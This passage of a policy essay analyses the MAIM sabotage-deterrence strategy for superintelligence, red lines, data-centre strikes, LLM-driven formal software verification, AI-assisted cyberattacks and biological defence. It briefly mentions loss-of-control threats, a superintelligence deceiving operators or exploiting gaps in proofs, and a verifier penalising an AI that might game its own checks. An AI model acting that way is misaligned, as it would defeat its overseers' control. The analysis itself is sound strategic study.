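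Hendrycks and colleagues use similar reasoning against two other strategies. Under a voluntary moratorium, governments would stop development once tests found that a model had a dangerous ability, such as hacking. But armed forces want that ability, so the test result might make them speed up. A treaty without verification does no better, because each side suspects the other of working in secret and continues its own work. Ramsey (2026) argues in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that self-interest could instead lead countries to a moratorium. The criticism also applies less to MIRI's draft treaty, which provides for inspectors and, as a last resort, attacks.

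The second strategy is monopoly, in which one project tries to reach superintelligence first and keep it from everyone else. The best-known version is the Manhattan Project-style programme that the USCC recommended. Hendrycks and colleagues picture a compound in the American desert, full of chips and easy to see from space. They argue that China wouldn't wait to see whether the Americans succeeded or lost control.

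### Keeping the threat limited

An attack on a data centre could start a war, so Hendrycks and colleagues want states to follow an escalation ladder. A state would begin with spying and covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks, and attack buildings only if those failed. The top rung is wider hostilities. The rival could back down at each rung. They also propose measures to keep the arrangement stable.

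| Measure | Purpose | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Clear rungs | A rival knows what it risks and can stop in time | It can work just below each rung |
| Remote data centres | An attack kills fewer people | Moving existing sites is slow and expensive |
| No hardening against sabotage | Nobody needs a missile to stop a project | Weights are easier to steal |
| Transparency | States don't attack harmless data centres | Inspectors can spy |
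| A joint off-switch | States can stop a project without attacking it | Each must trust the other not to misuse it |

The advice against hardening is the most difficult to follow. Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, suggests in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that anyone who favours MAIM should not want laboratories to reach the top level of cybersecurity. A laboratory one level lower might stop criminals and terrorists but not a superpower.

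The superpower could then steal the weights as well as sabotage them. One defender of MAIM, in a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, counts theft as a kind of maiming attack because it narrows the gap between rivals. Theft helps if the danger is domination by one state, but it makes things worse if the danger is loss of control, because two states then have the system.

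### Prevention instead of retaliation

MAIM works differently from Mutual Assured Destruction, which its name recalls. In the Cold War each side could absorb a nuclear attack and still destroy the attacker, so neither attacked. Under MAIM a state sabotages its rival before the rival has attacked anyone. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, and say that critics are wrong to judge MAIM by the standards of retaliation.

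Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at the American research organisation RAND, thinks MAIM is flawed because it differs from nuclear deterrence. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he argues that peace between the nuclear powers depended on neither side being able to launch a successful first strike, while MAIM makes first strikes a policy.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) puts the contrast into a formula. Let *I* be the cost of launching a nuclear first strike, *π* the chance that it destroys the enemy's arsenal, and *D* the damage from retaliation if it doesn't. The strike is worthwhile only if the prize is greater than

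*V** = (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*) / *π*.

If *I* is 10, *π* is 50 per cent and *D* is 1,000, the prize has to be greater than 1,020. If *D* is 2,000, the prize has to be greater than 2,020, so harsher retaliation makes everyone safer.

In the paper's model of a race to AGI, *D*, the harm from a global catastrophe, drops out of the formula. A country that waits doesn't reduce the chance of a catastrophe, because its rival may cause one anyway, so even the prospect of a very severe one doesn't make anyone more careful. MAIM is meant to change that by giving a country that waits a reliable way to stop its rival. Waiting would then make the country safer, and the fear of disaster would become a reason to wait. Most criticism of MAIM is about whether a country could realistically stop its rival reliably.

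### What does a sabotaged state lose?

Mazarr and two colleagues at RAND, Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller, had earlier argued that even a believable threat of sabotage might not deter anyone. They reasoned that a state would be about equally badly off whether it stopped building or built and suffered sabotage, since it would lose its AI programme either way.

How much this matters depends on how likely the sabotage is to succeed. Suppose that success is worth 100 to a state, that stopping is worth 0, and that sabotage costs it *L*. If *p* is the chance that rivals disable the project, building is worth 100(1 − *p*) − *Lp*. The threat deters the state only if this is negative, which means that

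*p* > 100 / (100 + *L*).

| Cost of sabotage to the builder | Chance of disablement needed to deter it |
|---|---|
| 10 (only the money invested) | 91% |
| 50 | 67% |
| 100 | 50% |
| 300 | 25% |

So the RAND critics are nearly right. If the builder risks only its investment, rivals have to be almost certain to stop it.

That certainty is hard to reach, because rivals have to detect the project in time, be willing to attack it and succeed. If the chance of each is 90 per cent, the chance of all three is 73 per cent. For the combined chance to reach 91 per cent, the chance of each has to be about 97 per cent. A state can also try again after an attack. If rivals have a 90 per cent chance of disabling each attempt, a state that makes five attempts has a 41 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

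A state that fears its rival is harder to deter. If giving up exposes it to domination, which it scores at −50, success improves its position by 150 instead of 100. The chance of disablement needed to deter it then rises from 91 to 94 per cent, or from 50 to 60 per cent if sabotage sets it back by 100.

Fear of AI has the opposite effect. Like the offer of access to chips, the threat of sabotage works best on governments that are already worried. If an undisturbed project has a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe scored at −900, in proportion to the invented game's other scores, building is worth only 50, and a threat with an 83 per cent chance of success is enough to deter it. If the risk is 9 per cent, building is worth 10 and the threat needs only a 50 per cent chance of success.

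Rivals could also add to the threat of sabotage by threatening things that have nothing to do with AI. MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, an essay by David Abecassis, who co-wrote the draft treaty, explains why this is dangerous. Strategists distinguish denial, which makes a project fail, from punishment, which makes a state regret the project even if it succeeds. Denial is usually less provocative. But if denial isn't reliable enough, a state that depends on MAIM has to turn to punishment, which raises the risk of war.

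Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't prevent superintelligence. If states reserve their worst threats for the riskiest methods, such as fully automated research, a determined rival may choose safer ones. It will also have to spend money on defences instead of research, and hardening its project will reveal its intentions.

These are real benefits, but defences both help and hinder deterrence. If the rival spends another 10 on them, it loses 20 if sabotage succeeds, and the chance of success needed to deter it falls from 91 to 83 per cent. But the defences also make sabotage less likely to succeed. The reply therefore shows that threats could make a race slower and perhaps safer, but a country that means to stay out of the race needs more than that.

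### Would governments understand the danger and dare to act?

Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that states would behave as MAIM predicts. For MAIM to work, a government has to realise that it is about to be dominated, and it may not. China might expect to keep up by stealing American models, or trust its nuclear weapons to protect it whatever the Americans build. At present most people regard training an AI model as normal business and a missile strike on a data centre as outrageous.

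The attacker may also be deterred. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the Trump administration's 2018 nuclear posture review left open the option of a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. They might also worry that the attack wouldn't work, since a developer can rebuild a data centre or move its training elsewhere.

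Hendrycks and Khoja answer that intelligence agencies and cyber commands already spy on rivals and prepare cyberattacks, so they don't need much foresight to get ready. They expect norms to change as the danger becomes clear, and remark that Mutual Assured Destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930 too. They respond to the doubt about domination by arguing that a lead of a few months could become enormous once AI takes over AI research.

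Wildeford and Delaney's last worry is that nobody may be able to tell who carried out an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this doesn't matter, because the risk of losing a project deters a state whoever is responsible. But in the same essay they say that early attacks can warn a rival that it has crossed a line, which works only if the rival knows who is warning it. If an American laboratory loses a month's work and can't tell whether the cause was China, Russia or a bug, it learns nothing about China's limits and may blame the wrong country.

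Delaney later put numbers on each step of the argument:

1. China would expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States had superintelligence (about 70 per cent).
2. In that case China would attack, and would delay American AI by at least six months (about 60 per cent).
3. The United States would then back down rather than risk a world war (about 60 per cent).

He multiplies these to get about 25 per cent, which he describes as the chance that MAIM slows AI by six months or more. But his second step already includes the six-month delay, so on his figures the chance of such a delay is 42 per cent, and 25 per cent is the chance that the United States also gives way. Even the higher figure is too low for a government that plans to hold back and rely on sabotage for its safety.

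### Is AI-run research still a usable red line?

A threat of sabotage needs a red line, meaning an act that would provoke the sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues chose "intelligence recursion", by which they mean fully autonomous AI research. Hendrycks and Khoja distinguish this from today's research, in which AI only assists.

Abecassis sees two opposite problems with this line. Once recursion starts, it might move too fast for anyone to identify it and respond. Before that, AI might take over research so gradually that no particular moment would justify an attack. He compares this to salami slicing, in which an aggressor makes a series of gains that are each too small to start a war.

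METR's estimate of faster progress at Anthropic makes the second problem more pressing. METR's report is public, so any analyst in Beijing can read it, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #194*, listed it as one of the three big stories of the week. But people still take part in Anthropic's research, so the company has not crossed the line as Hendrycks and Khoja define it.

A laboratory could speed up its research a great deal before that research became fully autonomous. Suppose that it is ten years of unaided human research away from superintelligence, and that the AI's share of the work takes almost no time. If people still do a tenth of the work, the laboratory needs one year. If they do a hundredth, it needs about five weeks. Experiments on real chips would add time, but the most dangerous part of the acceleration may still be over by the time research is fully autonomous.

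Hendrycks and Khoja think critics ask for too much precision. They point out that nobody has used a cyberattack to take down the American power grid, even though nobody knows exactly how much damage would bring a nuclear response. They also say recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence under most projections, which would leave rivals plenty of time to act.

The comparison with the power grid isn't very good. Nobody takes down a power grid gradually in the course of ordinary business, but a laboratory can approach recursion just by giving its AI more to do each month. The reply about timing is stronger, because a process that takes a year gives rivals a chance to intervene, though they may need longer than that.

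*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) studies this in a game where a state can make a secret advance that benefits it later. The paper links the time available for a response to what it takes to deter the advance, and treats deterrence as possibly temporary. As a simple illustration, suppose that rivals need two months on average to notice a project, decide what to do and disable it, and that they are equally likely to do so on any day. Success is again worth 100.

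| Time before the project succeeds | Chance that rivals stop it first | What sabotage must cost to deter it |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 95% | 5 |
| 4 months | 86% | 16 |
| 2 months | 63% | 58 |
| 1 month | 39% | 154 |

If the builder would lose only its investment of 10, rivals need a window about 2.4 times as long as their average response time, or nearly five months. When faster research or larger data centres shorten the window to a month, rivals have to threaten something far more valuable than the project.

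Abecassis therefore wants red lines much earlier, such as at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centres. Other states can observe both and would have more time to respond. He accepts that this would delay some of the benefits of AI. Hendrycks and Khoja allow for earlier lines, saying that better transparency could help states commit to them. A red line at a certain amount of computing power would be much like a compute cap, but enforced by sabotage instead of a treaty's penalties.

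### Attacking the wrong project

Even a well-chosen red line is no use if states can't see who has crossed it. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold makes this criticism in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). He thinks states would rely too much on counting chips and data centres and could miss a better algorithm. His example is DeepSeek's R1 model, which surprised American officials in January 2025. Progress may also come in bursts too fast for intelligence agencies to follow, and may be spread over many laboratories and sites. Spying can also cause a crisis, because the rival can't tell whether a spy wants to monitor its work or steal it.

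The United States might miss a Chinese breakthrough and fail to act. It might also see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service, mistake this for an attempt to build superintelligence, and attack needlessly. Arnold fears that two frightened governments would each decide to strike first.

False alarms would probably be common, because most large AI projects are not secret bids for domination. Suppose 5 in 100 are. If an intelligence agency recognises 90 per cent of the dangerous projects and wrongly suspects 10 per cent of the rest, it will raise about 14 alarms, and 9 or 10 of them will be false. A government would need much better evidence than a single alarm before attacking.

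AI can also cause false alarms. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War — and No One Seems to Care* (Biddle, 2026) describes an incident that CNN had reported. In the spring of 2026, an analyst at US Special Operations Command used a large language model to write an intelligence report. The report wrongly stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and the American military quickly prepared to intercept the ship by force. Agencies that monitor AI projects will probably use AI too, and a training run is much harder to assess than a ship.

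Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility makes conflict more likely but say that this is true of any race to superintelligence. They argue that frightened states would attack in a less organised way without MAIM, which at least encourages them to talk, explain their limits and start with small measures. This is a good argument against letting the race continue, but a weaker one against a treaty, which lets a government ask for an explanation and an inspection before anyone attacks.

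### What Iran's strikes on data centres showed

In early March 2026, during the American and Israeli war with Iran, Iranian drones hit Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. Fortune (2026) reported that these were believed to be the first deliberate air strikes on data centres. The centres went offline, and people across the region had trouble with banking, payments and delivery apps. The American military also uses Amazon's cloud, including to run Anthropic's Claude for some intelligence work. Iran's Fars News Agency said Iran targeted the Bahrain site because such centres support the enemy's armed forces, but it is not publicly known whether the strikes affected any military work.

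The strikes show that a state weaker than the United States can knock out large data centres, as MAIM assumes. They also show how closely military and civilian computing are connected, which makes it hard to attack an AI project without hurting the public.

The strikes seem to have been less successful as deterrence. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, interprets them as part of an attempt to re-establish deterrence by hurting America's Gulf allies. According to Soliman (2026), in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans*, Iran tried to create hesitation about the Emirates' AI plans and failed. This fits the RAND criticism, because a country that expects to gain a great deal from AI can tolerate losing a few buildings.

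Iran's strikes are still a poor test of MAIM, because Iran was already at war, wasn't trying to stop a superintelligence, and hit two countries without nuclear weapons. Delaney thinks a Chinese strike on Texas would seem less outlandish if China and the United States were already fighting over Taiwan, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to turn into war. Mazarr wrote in early 2026 that neither government seemed to be thinking in terms of MAIM yet.

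### When computing disperses

The sabotage that MAIM threatens is easiest when a rival's chips are in a few huge buildings. As the chips are spread across more sites, an attacker can reach a smaller share of them. Abecassis notes that even Stuxnet, the cyberweapon used against Iran, probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. He thinks sabotage would mostly delay AI projects rather than end them.

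The delay depends on how fast a state replaces what it lost. If the computing power used in the largest training runs keeps growing fivefold a year, losing a share *s* of its chips sets a state back by ln(1/(1 − *s*)) / ln 5 years.

| Share of chips lost | Delay |
|---|---|
| 11% | 4 weeks |
| 50% | 5 months |
| 90% | 17 months |
| 99% | 2.9 years |

A state that also lost its chip suppliers would take longer to recover. But an attacker has to destroy nine-tenths of the rival's chips to gain even a year and a half. Mazarr says neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other country without using nuclear weapons.

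Better cybersecurity would remove the milder options for sabotage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum like that MAIM would slow both sides down, but they warn that if covert sabotage and cyberattacks stopped working, only the threat of missiles would remain, which they call dangerously unstable. A country that is behind in AI has the most reason to sabotage the leader, but it may be the first left with only that threat, because it may also be behind in hacking, as Kimi K3 was in the government tests.

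RAND researchers now recommend dispersal to keep the peace. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI, and that the United States also hide, spread out and defend its own systems so that an attack would gain little. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also calls for AI infrastructure that can withstand an attack, and states that the strategy isn't meant to slow AI down.

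Mazarr is relaxed about the speed of AI because he expects superintelligence to arrive in many small, uneven steps, none of which would let one country dominate. If he's right, countries have little to gain from sabotage and a lot to lose. METR's estimate gives rivals more reason to doubt him, though progress that is twice as fast can still be gradual. His plan addresses the danger of a system escaping its builders through early warning and broad work on alignment and control, but it doesn't try to slow development.

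Dispersing and hiding data centres to protect them from missiles would also make a treaty harder to verify, because inspectors, like saboteurs, need to know where the chips are. A country could declare its sites and still defend them, but that would give a possible attacker a list of targets.

The defender of MAIM who commented on Wildeford and Delaney's article suggests that states could agree to keep their computing centralised, visible and open to attack. That would solve much of the problem, but it would be an arms-control agreement, and someone would have to verify it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) considers mutual threats of sabotage a possible default if governments do nothing else, but also says that stability would require each side to have enough visibility into the other's projects and enough ability to disrupt them.

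Hendrycks and colleagues hope the threat of sabotage will produce that visibility, because a state that fears an attack has a reason to let inspectors in. Abecassis finds this circular, since a government can't credibly threaten to attack a project for crossing a line unless it can already tell when the line has been crossed, and it needs inspectors for that. The argument is only partly circular, because satellites and spies can find the largest data centres without permission, and a threat based on what they find might win access to the rest. But this works only while the largest data centres matter most, so governments that want to use the threat of sabotage to get a treaty should do so before computing disperses.

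If they don't, they may get what Abecassis has seen in tabletop exercises, where teams playing the American and Chinese governments often secretly sabotaged each other's AI projects. Both sides lost time but kept building.

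## How would a country that holds back defend itself?

A country that refuses to build autonomous AI may still face systems built by others. Treaties and threats of sabotage could fail to stop a rival, negotiations could take years, and criminals could get hold of stolen or released models. Aguirre thinks such a country could use tool AI to strengthen its own defences and end up safer than it would be in a race.

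### An Apollo programme

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre argues that a Manhattan Project for AGI would hardly speed up American progress, because companies are already putting about as much money and talent into AI as they can. It would mainly provoke China into starting a similar project, alarm other rivals such as Russia, and make agreements harder to reach.

He would prefer something like the Apollo programme, which put people on the Moon. The government would pay for:

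- security features in AI chips, and systems for managing the chips
- formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program has some property, such as an off-switch that works
- rewriting existing software, with the help of AI, so that it is provably secure
- a national programme of AI-assisted science.

Secure chips and reliable off-switches mostly help a country control its own AI, while rewritten software would also protect it from AI built by others. Aguirre gives no budget or timetable, but Apollo took eight years to reach the Moon, so a programme on that scale would have barely begun when a six-month pause ended.

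### Drones, chips and terrorists

The threat of sabotage won't restrain a terrorist group, so Hendrycks and colleagues also want to keep dangerous AI from such groups. Exporters would need a licence that names the buyer of each advanced chip. AI companies would guard against spies among their staff, and would check who a customer was before letting a model discuss dangerous viruses. Governments would agree never to allow the release of a model as capable as an expert virologist.

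For defence against other states, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend ordinary military and industrial strength. Many countries depend on Chinese manufacturers for important drone parts, which China could withhold in a war. A Chinese invasion of Taiwan would hurt Western AI much more than China's, so they want governments to subsidise domestic chip factories, even though the chips would cost more.

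A country can do all of this without building AGI. A drone that finds its own way to a target is autonomous but narrow, so Aguirre's rules would treat it much more leniently than a general agent.

But the two plans conflict over computer security, because the secure software Aguirre wants would also make it harder to sabotage an AI project without using missiles.

### How a proof keeps attackers out

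Many attacks exploit mistakes in how a program uses memory. Suppose a program stores a message in a block of 64 bytes, but a mistake lets a user read 80. The extra 16 bytes may contain somebody's password. A similar mistake in writing to memory can let an attacker insert their own instructions. *Adversarial Agent Collaboration for Correctness Improvements of C to Safe Rust Translation* (2025) cites a Microsoft report that 70 per cent of the company's catalogued vulnerabilities came from memory errors.

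Testing can't find every flaw in a program. Sewell and Pichon-Pharabod (2026) point out in *Escaping the Quicksand* that even a program with a megabyte of input has vastly more possible inputs than the universe has atoms. Engineers can test only a tiny fraction of them, and an attacker needs only one exploitable input that they missed.

A proof covers every input at once. Suppose a block holds *cap* bytes, the program has already read *pos* of them, and a user asks for *len* more. The program first replaces *len* with *cap* − *pos* if *len* is larger. The read then ends at

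*pos* + *len* ≤ *pos* + (*cap* − *pos*) = *cap*,

so it can't go past the end of the block, whatever number the user chose.

The proof holds whoever the user is, so it works equally well against every attacker, which is true of few other defences. A superintelligence could choose its input far more cleverly than a teenager could, but the proof covers every possible input.

Until recently, proofs took too much work for most software. Building seL4, the small core of an operating system, took about two person-years, and verifying it took about twenty. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, collections of code that other programs use.

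*Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) explains the method. Many libraries come with a small test program that feeds them random data. Anthropic and its partner Theorem compile the library and its test program together, with extra checks that turn any memory error into a crash. Claude then writes a proof that the combined program never crashes on any input smaller than 64 megabytes, and a separate program called Rocq checks the proof. If Claude finds a real bug, it repairs the library and starts again. The system penalises repairs so that Claude doesn't simply rewrite the program until it can't crash.

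The proofs typically run to about 600,000 lines, but people hardly need to read them. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if an AI writes nonsense, because the checker will reject an invalid proof. Writing proofs is therefore a good use for an AI that nobody fully trusts. Claude also found hundreds of bugs along the way, some of which appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes.

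### What the proof leaves exposed

A proof establishes only the exact claim being proved. Lim and colleagues give the example of a library that limits each request to the size of a block of data instead of the number of bytes left in it. On the first read, the two limits are the same, so if the test program reads only once, Claude can correctly prove that the program never crashes. But someone who requests 40 bytes twice from a 64-byte block will read 16 bytes past its end. Lim and colleagues have written better test programs for 29 libraries. These try every permitted order of requests, but are harder to prove safe.

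The proof also assumes that the chip behaves as mathematically described. In 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre, a flaw in most modern processors that let attackers extract secrets even from programs without bugs. Anthropic's proofs are also limited to RISC-V, a chip design that few large computers use. In October 2026 the security firm Zellic published a proof about a complete program for the far more common x86 design. In *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, Leip (2026) believes this proof is the first of its kind.

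Attackers can also get in through people. In 2024 an engineer discovered that a trusted volunteer had hidden a backdoor in the package that contains liblzma, a widely used compression library. Shlyakhtun, Gryzlov and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST*, have since used AI agents to prove that parts of liblzma handle memory safely under stated assumptions. Such a proof wouldn't have ruled out the backdoor, which didn't depend on a memory error. Attackers can misuse even a system that works perfectly. India's cybersecurity agency has warned of AI-assisted attacks that abuse firms' trusted procedures to trigger unauthorised payments, according to The Hacker News' *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (2026).

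Old software may be the biggest gap. Sewell and Pichon-Pharabod think there is far too much of it to replace wholesale. AI can translate old C code into Rust, a language that prevents most memory errors, but the translation often behaves differently from the original on untested inputs. Strange Attractor's *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* describes small, widely used programs of under 200,000 lines as a lower-risk place to start, and recommends other defences that can be ready sooner.

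Removing most of a system's flaws helps much less against a strong attacker than against a weak one. If a system has *n* flaws and an attacker has a chance *q* of finding each, the attacker's chance of finding at least one is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*.

| Flaws left | *q* = 2% | *q* = 10% | *q* = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 87% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 30 | 45% | 96% | nearly 100% |
| 6 | 11% | 47% | 98% |
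| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Fixing 70 of 100 flaws roughly halves the danger from the weakest attacker in the table but barely reduces the danger from the strongest. A proof can eliminate one kind of flaw from one program, but no country can do that for every kind of flaw in everything it uses.

### Who is ahead in computer security?

Attackers' use of AI advanced quickly in 2026. In May, Google reported the first confirmed case of criminals using AI to develop a working attack on a flaw unknown to the software's maker, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The criminals made mistakes that probably spoiled their plan, and Google told the maker about the flaw. As of September, Google had still not seen anyone run a fully autonomous attack, according to CyberInsider, but it had seen one by mid-November.

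*Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes how the system, which Google named "exploit_agent", watches widely used programs for security patches and compares the code before and after each patch to find the flaw. It then writes and launches an attack on computers that haven't installed the patch. The stolen data that investigators found pointed to French media, entertainment and education websites.

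Google also counted 22 attacks on previously unknown flaws in August 2026, compared with 11 per month earlier in the year and 8 per month in 2025. Better detection may explain part of the rise, and the figures don't show how many of the attacks used AI. But Switzerland has confirmed its first five attacks using AI agents, and four succeeded, including two on critical infrastructure, according to The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026).

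The attackers can be stopped. Otto reports that the automated tools leave obvious traces, and that most of the hundreds of supposed attacks on two newly patched flaws in PHP, a language for building websites, didn't work. Defenders can also use AI to find bugs, although Sewell and Pichon-Pharabod think AI bug-finding helps attackers at least as much.

Defense depends a lot on how quickly people install patches. If attackers need two days to turn a patch into an attack, a browser that updates itself within a day stays safe, but a water company that takes six months is vulnerable for nearly all of that time. Writing patches faster doesn't help the water company, because attackers use the patch to find the flaw. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that some infrastructure can't stop running for an update, and some of its software comes from companies that no longer exist. They conclude that attackers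 have the advantage against infrastructure, but defenders can do well with software that updates often.

So far the evidence supports the proposals for restraint. A country that holds back could defend itself much better by replacing the oldest equipment in its power stations and hospitals, and it doesn't need advanced AI to do that.

### When a person is too slow

Tool AI is supposed to stay under human control, but some attacks may be over before a person can react. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) gives defenders advice about "machine-speed intrusions" by attackers who use AI agents. If an intruder starts with one computer and doubles the number it controls every minute, it will have about a thousand after ten minutes. An engineer who takes fifteen minutes to read the alert and approve a response would be too late to prevent this.

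A narrow automatic system could disconnect the first few computers affected by an attack within seconds. This fits Aguirre's idea of a tool, because the system does only one kind of thing and people can reverse what it does. But an attacker might set off false alarms to make the system disconnect a hospital, so people would have to decide in advance which machines it may never disconnect.

A general agent would probably be better at the harder job of working out what an unfamiliar intruder is doing across a large network. Aguirre's rules would put such an agent in the most tightly regulated tier short of a ban. A country that obeyed them might therefore defend itself more slowly than a rival that didn't, and its generals would have a good argument for an exception.

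Armies face the same problem with drones and missiles. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that officers who must approve every action may end up clicking "accept, accept, accept". They think explicit human approval may matter less for each small engagement than for actions that are severe or likely to escalate. Without approval for those actions, a minor mistake by an AI could start a "flash war", much as automated trading contributed to a sudden stock-market crash in 2010. This seems right, because the two sides usually still have time to talk after one shoots down an incoming drone, but may not after an automatic counterattack.

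### Biological attacks

Defence is weaker in biology. In 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released sarin, a nerve gas, in the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring over 5,000. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that AI could help a similar group design and spread a disease, which would do more damage than sarin because germs multiply. They reported in 2025 that some AI systems without safeguards already beat experts on many virology tests. Doing well on a test is much easier than growing a virus in a laboratory, so the systems may help a beginner less than those scores suggest.

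The defender's main difficulty is time. Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genome in January 2020, but American regulators didn't authorise it until December. AI could shorten the design stage further, but that stage was already the quickest. An unchecked outbreak that began with ten cases and doubled every five days would have infected about ten million people after a hundred days.

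In biology, the closest equivalent to a formal proof is a defence that works without anyone having to identify the germ. Good respirators and building air filters catch airborne particles whatever genes they carry. A country could stockpile respirators and improve ventilation without advanced AI. These measures would slow an epidemic but wouldn't end it, and they do nothing against diseases spread through food or insects.

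Companies that make DNA to order can also refuse dangerous requests. In 2025 Microsoft researchers showed that AI could redesign toxic proteins so that the companies' screening software often missed them. The updated software caught most of the redesigned versions, but not all.

Hendrycks and colleagues therefore rely mainly on keeping the most dangerous models away from terrorists. Aguirre also wants strict limits on releasing powerful models, but he expects any ability AI acquires to spread eventually, because AI is useful software. On that view, preventing proliferation gains time to build the slower defences.

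### How much can defence achieve?

Even defences that are far from perfect can make restraint more attractive, because they reduce what a rival gains by building first. In the invented game, winning is worth 10 and losing costs 10. If good defences halved both, a government that puts the risk of catastrophe at 5 per cent would gain only 0.25 by building alone, instead of 5. If inspectors caught half of all cheats, a penalty of just over 0.5 would then deter that government, compared with more than 10 without the defences.

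Defence also reduces how much a worried government has to trust its rival. Without defences, the government that put the risk at 11 per cent if it built alone and 16 per cent in a race had to be fairly sure that its rival wouldn't build before holding back was the better choice. With these defences, it would do very slightly better to hold back even if its rival was certain to build.

But those figures hold only if the defences work against whatever the rival builds. They might work against a stolen model, or an autonomous system somewhat better than the defender's tools. A superintelligence, though, could look for whatever the proofs had left out, deceive the people who run a system, or design weapons that don't depend on software flaws. Hendrycks and colleagues mention AI that could locate nuclear submarines and mobile missile launchers, which provably secure software would not hide, or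 a missile shield that would prevent retaliation. They also recall the American attempt in the 1980s to develop a shield against nuclear missiles, which never came close to stopping a full attack despite heavy spending.

Aguirre wrote in March 2025 that society could probably manage tool AI, at least while it remained about as powerful as the best systems of the time. AI has since become much better at hacking, and many of the defences he proposed are still at an early stage.

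A delay would give a country time to build defenses, which would protect it in the meantime from criminals and moderately stronger rivals. It couldn't rely on them against a rival's superintelligence, because by the time it learned whether they worked, it might be unable to recover. The proposals therefore still depend on preventing anyone from building superintelligence.
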